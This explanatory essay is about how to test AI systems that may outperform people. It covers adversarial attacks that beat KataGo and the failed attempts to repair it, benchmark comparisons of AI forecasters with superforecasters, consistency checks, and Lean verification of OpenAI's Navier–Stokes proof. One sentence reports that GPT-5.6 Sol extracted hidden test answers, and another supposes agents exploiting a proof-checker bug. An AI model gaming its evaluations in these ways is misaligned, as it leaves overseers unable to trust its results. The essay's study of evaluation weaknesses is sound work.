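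Game theorists call a strategy exploitable if some opponent can hold it below the result that perfect play would guarantee. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, and it calculates the worst-case opponent exactly for the games it studies. Nobody can do this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers train an attacker and see how well it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the algorithm used to train the attacker may limit the resulting estimate of exploitability. A failed attack therefore does not rule out a weakness, as is also the case in red-teaming.

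KataGo had trained on more than 50 million games, mostly against itself, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, but this did not protect it from the ring strategy. For that many games, the rule of three would give a tiny failure rate, but only against opponents like those KataGo had already met. Copies of KataGo are readily available opponents of exactly equal strength, but they share its blind spots, so neither side had much reason to try the ring strategy.

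Improving a program's worst-case performance can lower its average performance. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. Its designers wanted it to hold up against a perfect opponent, so against a weak one it may gamble when a slower, safer plan would probably have won. A ranking based on games against weak players could therefore place Obscuro below a more exploitable program.

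### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include positions with rings in its training. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games in which they examined 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring. A tester with a fixed set of attacks would have missed this remaining weakness.

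Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each version. The figure of 27 per cent comes from their summary, *Beyond the Board*.

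| Version under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
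| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table failed. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the results don't show a trend in KataGo's strength. The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network doesn't cause the weakness, so self-play training remains a likely cause.

Three of the intermediate versions from the nine rounds seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The last attacker then beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A tester who had stopped at one of those rounds would have wrongly reported that the program was robust.

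The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. This protection may not last if searching for weaknesses starts to take less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that needs no trained attacker to find situations in which a program fails.

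A commenter on the forum post asked whether KataGo has one or two faults or very many. The evidence is mixed. Most of the effective attacks are versions of the ring, but Tseng and colleagues also found one in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't legally recapture. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the program Shin played in 2026 had the same faults.

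### Do people lose to tricks as well?

A defender of KataGo could reply that strong human players also lose to tricks they haven't seen before, and nobody concludes that they are bad at Go. Shin's first game seems to support this. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he struggled against an unfamiliar opening move, later miscalculated, and lost from a position where the broadcasters' software had given him a 99 per cent chance of winning.

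But two days later Shin chose a different opening, kept the position simpler and won. The version of KataGo that Pelrine played did not change between games, so he could win 14 times with the same idea. Even after retraining on thousands of examples, KataGo's networks lost to variations on the ring that people find no harder than the original. Tseng and colleagues say a person can easily explain the defence to a novice. The reply is fair to KataGo's skill in ordinary games, but a player who kept losing to the same trick after months of lessons on it would not seem reliable.

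The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because the attackers trained against KataGo, so it's unsurprising that their tricks fail against people. No one has trained a program for a million games against a fixed copy of a professional's play. Such a program might find blunders that professionals make and KataGo would easily avoid. The experiments show that KataGo has weaknesses that people don't share, but they don't measure how badly people would play against an opponent trained to exploit them.

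## Forecasting systems: predictions scored after the event and checked for consistency before it

A game of Go produces a winner within hours, but even an expert can't mark a forecast of next year's election right or wrong until the votes are in. After that, anyone who follows the news can score it, so a tester who records a system's forecasts and waits doesn't need to be good at forecasting.

### Scoring a probability

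Forecasters usually give probabilities, and one event can't show whether a probability was right. If a program gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, 70 per cent may still have been the right figure. Testers therefore average over many forecasts, most often with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a useful forecaster has to average less than that.

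The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is p = q. When the true chance of rain is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says so will score 0.21 on average, and one who claims to be certain of rain will score 0.30. Even a perfect forecaster can't average below 0.21 on such days. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for politics or economics, so a Brier score means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions to compare it with.

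### The best AI forecasters and the best people

Researchers usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, includes this comparison. Half its questions come from databases of information such as share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

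In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. That doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because with few enough questions almost any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable.

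The comparison relies on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they normally work in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but trials support its point about teams, having found that they do better than individuals.

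Another problem with market questions is that forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus found that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

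Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did clearly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Still, a good score on these questions may mostly reflect the skill of the people who set the price. A system that copies prices will have nothing to copy when a client asks about something nobody is betting on, much like Block's Jones, who copied grandmasters' chess moves.

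On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a large forecasting website, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, there were hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

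Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each group's forecasts and gives the bots a head-to-head score, where zero means equal performance. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

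The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. None of these results shows an ability far beyond human forecasting, but such an ability would show up in the scores because the outcomes don't depend on what any person could have predicted.

### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Close contests take a lot of questions to settle. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. To detect an average difference of 0.01 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a tester needs about

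$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 380$$

resolved questions. A difference of 0.01 is not trivial. By the formula for the expected score, it is what a forecaster loses by being ten percentage points away from the true probability on every question. Even with 380 questions, the tester would miss a real difference of this size about half the time, and it takes nearly 800 to find it four times out of five.

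In the spring, Metaculus's bots and professionals shared 99 questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been clearly worse than the professionals or somewhat better. If the true gap was 1.25 points, the tournament would have needed about 830 questions for the interval to exclude zero. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, describes a 64-market trial whose authors said it was too small to distinguish their system's performance from the market's.

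These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one election may all depend on the same late swing in the vote, and would then provide little more information than one question. Testers can ask about unrelated events instead, but the number of events worth forecasting in any four months is limited.

### Predicting protein shapes before publication

Scientists use the same design when the answer already exists but isn't public. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. Biologists who have measured a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence before publishing the shape. Teams submit their predictions by a deadline, and assessors compare them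 with the measurements.

The main score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If the shares are 80, 92, 97 and 99 per cent, the prediction scores 92. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Predictions that score about 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

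No biologist could have confirmed those shapes by looking at them, and AlphaFold couldn't have memorised unpublished results. CASP also needs far fewer cases than a forecasting tournament. A forecaster who rightly calls an event unlikely still scores badly if it happens, but most of these proteins have a definite shape, and each one tests the positions of many amino acids at once.

The laboratory measurements aren't perfect, so when a prediction scores near the top of the scale, a remaining mismatch may be the laboratory's error. CASP also covers only proteins whose structures laboratories have measured. If no laboratory method works on a protein, AlphaFold's score on other proteins supports its prediction only to the extent that the protein resembles them.

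### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

Testers can sometimes find out that a forecast is wrong before the event happens. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that a candidate will win and, asked separately, a 70 per cent chance that the same candidate won't. These probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.2, so at least one is wrong. Testers can't tell which, but the two errors add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. By the formula for the expected score, the model's expected score, averaged over the two questions, is at least 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's.

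Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method. A tester looks for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their correct answers, even if nobody knows those answers. A model f passes the check if

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big)$$

In the election example, P is "each question is the opposite of the other" and Q is "the probabilities sum to one". The tester has to understand the relation but doesn't have to be able to answer the questions.

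They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table gives the share of cases in which a model broke a rule by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
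| Two ways of calculating the chance that both of two events happen agree (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers questions such as what the men's 100-metre record will be in each of several future years, since the record can't get slower. Random variation in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the large differences between their answers to reworded questions. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but GPT-4's result on Bayes' rule suggests that harder checks can still reveal errors after a model has mostly learned to pass the easy ones.

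Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any grandmaster. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling does not change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in about 1,200 (0.6 per cent) and by more than 0.5 in about 180. Even a beginner can see that those ratings conflict.

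Other checks found fewer failures. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the rating, but the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05 per cent of 400,000 positions. Swapping the two sides' pieces produced a change that large in 0.01 per cent, and playing Leela's recommended move did so in 0.2 per cent. In one master-level game, the recommended move cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68 per cent to zero because it let White force checkmate.

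Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of between three and 6.6. The researchers also ran a search that repeatedly altered positions to make the ratings disagree as much as possible, and it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. As with the attacks on KataGo, a tester who only sampled ordinary positions would have overestimated the program's reliability. An inconsistency proves that a rating is wrong, but it does not prove that the program is weak, because Leela can misjudge one position in a thousand and still win nearly every game against people.

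Waiting may not help to score legal decisions, because if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it.

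They also tested a program that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Rewording whichever fact the program relied on most reversed its prediction in half the cases where it had predicted no violation, but in only 7 per cent of those where it had predicted one. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

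These checks would be more useful if they also predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how badly various AI forecasters broke ten rules and compared the results with their Brier scores on questions that had resolved. They measured inconsistency partly in money. A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for the same ticket on the Republicans. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar.

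In general, the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. With a statistical measure that combined all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.85 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.66 on questions based on news articles. Errors on a general knowledge test predicted the Brier scores less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

The individual rules differed widely in how well they predicted accuracy. One of the best was the rule that the chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens. In the money measure, violations of this rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters who broke that rule more tended to be slightly more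 accurate. The researchers tested only a small set of forecasters, and part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency itself improves accuracy by building a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted consistency rule less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better at following other rules. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its failures on that check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but it did worse on reworded questions.

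A developer who trains a model to pass the checks could therefore destroy their value as evidence. The simplest way to pass some of them is to answer 50 per cent to every question, which requires no knowledge. A program that does this never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite, or about two wordings of the same question. It fails the rule for two events, which would require it to answer 25 per cent (half of a half) for both happening. This may be one reason why that rule was more informative.

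Consistency checks can reveal some errors but can't establish that an answer is right, because a forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Any set of weights on the possible futures that sums to one gives consistent probabilities. Someone who had read only the newspapers of 1990 could give consistent forecasts about the Soviet Union's next five-year plan, even though the country dissolved in 1991. Similarly, KataGo probably misjudged the ring attack whichever colour it was playing, so swapping the colours would not have revealed the mistake.

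### What waiting cannot settle

Forecasts about events decades away can't be scored in time to help anyone who needs to use them now. A tester would need hundreds of resolved questions about the 2040s, and by then the system that answered them would be long out of date. According to Hindustan Times, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. Testers can apply these checks immediately, but good results wouldn't establish that the forecasts are accurate.

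Asking about past events is quicker than waiting for future ones. The model must not have access to the outcomes, so testers use events from after its training and try to remove later information from its searches. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one system tested in this way had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its makers found leaked information in 1.65 per cent of search results. Even a small leak matters, because access to the answers to about 3 per cent of typical questions would be enough to create a gap of that size.

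Some forecasts change the events they describe. Suppose a system gives a bank an 80 per cent chance of failing, and regulators read the forecast and rescue the bank. The forecast gets a bad Brier score of 0.64, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the rescue. If depositors read it first, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Published forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent might therefore both prove accurate for the same bank, because the first would calm depositors and the second would frighten them. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't cover forecasts of this kind.

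People who want advice usually need to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains why such forecasts are hard to score. A forecast of how the economy will do if the Democrats win can be scored only if they win. Even then, the forecast may not show what their victory caused, because a bad economy might have helped them win and then continued.

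The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can score a forecast of the decision's effect. Nobody yet knows how well success in the game carries over to real policy. In an earlier test with ordinary questions, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse when a forecast depended on a condition.

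Even when outcomes are clear, looking only at the forecasters who did well can mislead people. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a bettor using any strategy has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. This would be strong evidence of skill for a trader chosen in advance, but it is weaker for one who became known because of the winnings, since among enough traders some will win spectacularly by luck.

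The same problem affects leaderboards. Dominus tests Cassi AI's system separately, without the correction for 527 comparisons, because the Forecasting Research Institute had already named it in July. In that test, the system beats the market. But the institute named it because it had scored well, presumably on many of the same questions, so luck could have helped it in both analyses. A fairer test would use only questions that resolved after the institute named the system and count every forecast the system made on them.

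## The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs: what a machine-checked proof verifies

Nobody can confirm a forecast before the event, but anyone who can follow a mathematical proof can check it at once, because it contains the reasons for its conclusion. Some AI-written proofs are now so long that hardly anyone can follow them, but a program can check every step if the proof is formal. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced AI-written proofs about two of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and formal versions of both are now public. Since then, people have mainly argued about what the programs verified, not whether they checked the steps correctly.

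### How Lean checks a proof

Both formal proofs are in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post. Here is a small theorem in Lean, which says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
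  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

Everything before the first `:= by` is the statement, which is that the polynomial is at least zero for every real number x with −1 ≤ x. The rest is the proof. It first rewrites the polynomial as (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when −1 ≤ x, so their product isn't negative either.

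The words `ring` and `linarith` call routines that work out algebra and simple inequalities. These routines are complicated and may have bugs, but they only produce a much more detailed proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of that proof against fixed logical rules and rejects any invalid step. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the routines or the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

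Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add their own. Someone who adds the axiom that 0 equals 1 can then prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which makes it accept a claim without a proof. People use it to sketch a long argument and fill in the details later, but a theorem that still depends on a `sorry` is unproved. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any remaining `sorry`, so readers don't have to search the code for these gaps.

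The kernel itself could have a bug. One reader of the blog Computational Complexity reported the impression that such bugs are rare and appear only in examples built to exploit them. Another thought a swarm of AI agents might well find and exploit one. This is plausible, since METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers during its tests. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution, because a proof that exploits a bug in one checker is less likely to pass both.

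An incorrect formal statement is a more likely source of error. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in a report on ten earlier Lean proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. This means reading the statement and every definition it relies on, because Lean attaches no meaning to names. If someone defines "prime" to mean "odd", Lean will accept an easy proof that there are infinitely many primes.

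In a July 2025 forum post, *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), Jonathan Washburn, who described himself as outside academia, announced a Lean proof of the whole Yang–Mills problem in 9,250 lines, with no added axioms and no `sorry`. It relied on an axiomatic framework he had developed himself. The final theorem is that there is an object with a property called `is_pure_su3_ym`. The code defines what that property means, and the definition need not match the physical theory the name suggests. Even if Lean accepts every line, a reader has to study that definition to know whether the theorem has anything to do with Yang–Mills theory.

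### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \nabla^2 u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

where u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can nevertheless reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

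In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth. Statement C is that there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no well-behaved solution lasts for all time. Statement D is the same as C, but for a fluid whose motion repeats in space.

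On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of both C and D. A smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches out. As the vortex's core shrinks, its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

OpenAI had started the search a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It assigned groups of AI agents to all the problems still open, using an unreleased model more capable than Astra. It asked some groups to prove A and B, and others to prove C and D. Nearly 100 agents soon found a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its programming agent, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between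 groups.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published a written paper and the Lean code together. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, draws attention to the joint publication because writing a formal proof was extremely tedious until very recently. Earlier Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

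Statement C of the prize problem explicitly allows a smooth applied force, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether a breakdown under such a force meets the prize's terms. The result leaves open whether a fluid can break down without a force, which is a different question. The article also treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt, but OpenAI couldn't have collected the prize yet. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

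According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct. If it is, the proof sets an impressive lower bound on what the system can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system would succeed. OpenAI tried the system on several famous problems at once and moved agents away from most of them partway through, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

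### A wrong argument and a correct Lean proof

The mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean code may contain a different argument from the one in OpenAI's paper. If it does, Lean has not checked the paper's argument, although many readers assumed it had.

They illustrate the problem with the cubic polynomial above. They gave Astra a written proof that factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it can't be negative because neither factor is. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial equals 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could easily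 have concluded that the original argument was sound.

A formal proof written by an AI system should be expected to differ sometimes from the written argument it was based on. The system starts with a formal statement and a written argument, drafts Lean code, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the formal statement, but not whether it follows the written argument. The system can therefore succeed by translating the argument faithfully, fixing a mistake in it, or finding an easier route. If the written argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

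Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code departs from the paper in this way. One example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns smooth functions F of two variables that repeat periodically. Let G be the function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, with an average value of zero. The lemma says that if F and its derivatives are small, G and its derivatives are small too. If ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest value that F or any of its first m orders of derivatives reaches, the two versions are

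$$\text{paper:}\quad \|G\|_m \le C_m \|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|G\|_m \le K_m \|F\|_{m+5}$$

where C_m and K_m don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs information about one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion about G.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. Suppose the proof uses j more derivatives of F than it needs to control in G. The size of a wave's contribution is then at most a constant times

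$$|k|^m \times (1+|k|) \times (1+|k|)^{-(m+j)} \le (1+|k|)^{1-j}$$

The first factor comes from taking m derivatives of G, the second from recovering G from its rate of change, and the third from the smoothness of F. The number of waves with frequency of about r grows in proportion to r, so the contributions add up to roughly

$$\sum_{r} r \times r^{1-j} = \sum_r r^{2-j}$$

For j = 3 this is the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. For j = 4 it is the sum of 1/r², which is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough and the paper's lemma appears to be right. The Lean proof uses five, which makes the sum converge more easily but gives a weaker lemma. Lean still accepted the final theorem, so its proof doesn't depend on the stronger version. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 has to check it independently.

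The second example comes from a step that statement C requires. Besides describing a fluid that breaks down, the paper must rule out a well-behaved solution that starts from the same conditions under the same force. It therefore shows that any two solutions of the kind it considers must have the same velocity, by bounding a quantity that involves the difference between their pressures. The Lean code proves a different bound, which includes an extra term and is hard to compare with the paper's. Its proof also uses a simpler result in place of one that the paper cites from a textbook.

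The researchers asked Astra to look for discrepancies in each of these passages, and it found both, taking a little over three minutes for each. They then checked its findings by hand, which took much longer. AI systems can therefore help find mismatches between a paper and its Lean code. But the researchers had told Astra where to look, and if it had reported no mismatch, that would have been weak evidence that there was none.

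Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and argue only that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. In that case, Lean has checked one and people still have to check the other.

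The written proof still matters after a computer has confirmed the theorem, because mathematicians want to know why a result is true, partly so that they can use the same ideas elsewhere. Few will read a very long Lean file to find out. They will learn the ideas from the paper, along with any mistake in it that isn't in the Lean proof.

### When the statement itself is mistranslated

A formal proof that follows a different route still proves its theorem. An error in the statement is more serious, because the program then verifies a different claim from the intended one. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified definitions and results. Meta reported that the AI had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but according to Bastounis and colleagues, a Lean user who read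 the code couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. They also describe another user who found that the proved parts of a book on algebraic geometry were already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. The kernel worked correctly throughout, which shows that passing its check means little if nobody who understands the subject has read the statements.

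Some mistranslations are hard to spot because every word seems to have its ordinary meaning. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is correct, but no such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and zero. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the remark even though the textbook's n doesn't exist.

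Bastounis and colleagues use a more general version of this example to prove that faithful translation can be extremely difficult. They replace the sum with a polynomial p that has whole-number coefficients, and define n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The definition makes sense only if

$$\exists n \;\, \forall x_1, \dots, x_k : \quad p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) \neq 0$$

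that is, if some n leaves the equation without a solution. They prove that when k is at least 9, no program can decide this correctly for every polynomial. A program still couldn't do it if it had a way to solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which is itself impossible to solve in general.

To see why, suppose a program could determine, for any particular n, whether the equation has a solution. It could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an n without one. If there is no such n, the search never ends, so the program never establishes that the definition is empty. The theorem shows that no other method avoids this in every case. The researchers make the task harder still, with no upper limit, by adding further layers of "there is" and "for all" to the definition.

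The theorem applies to a translator that has to give a correct verdict on every possible text. It doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate, and it would apply equally to people if they could do only what a program can. A translator can also easily avoid the problem in the textbook example. A mathematician who defines the smallest number with some property should first prove that such a number exists, so the translator can ask for that proof instead of trying to decide whether the number exists. The Navier–Stokes discrepancies and Meta's textbooks are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

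### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but nobody had shown that the full quantum version makes mathematical sense without approximations. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten set out the official Millennium problem. A solution has to show that the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and that it has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive energy.

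On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem. According to Mint, the written proof is 1,147 pages long, the Lean version has about a million lines, and the result does not settle the mass gap. OpenAI didn't publish either version at first, but gave both to a committee of five physicists. The chair was David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten.

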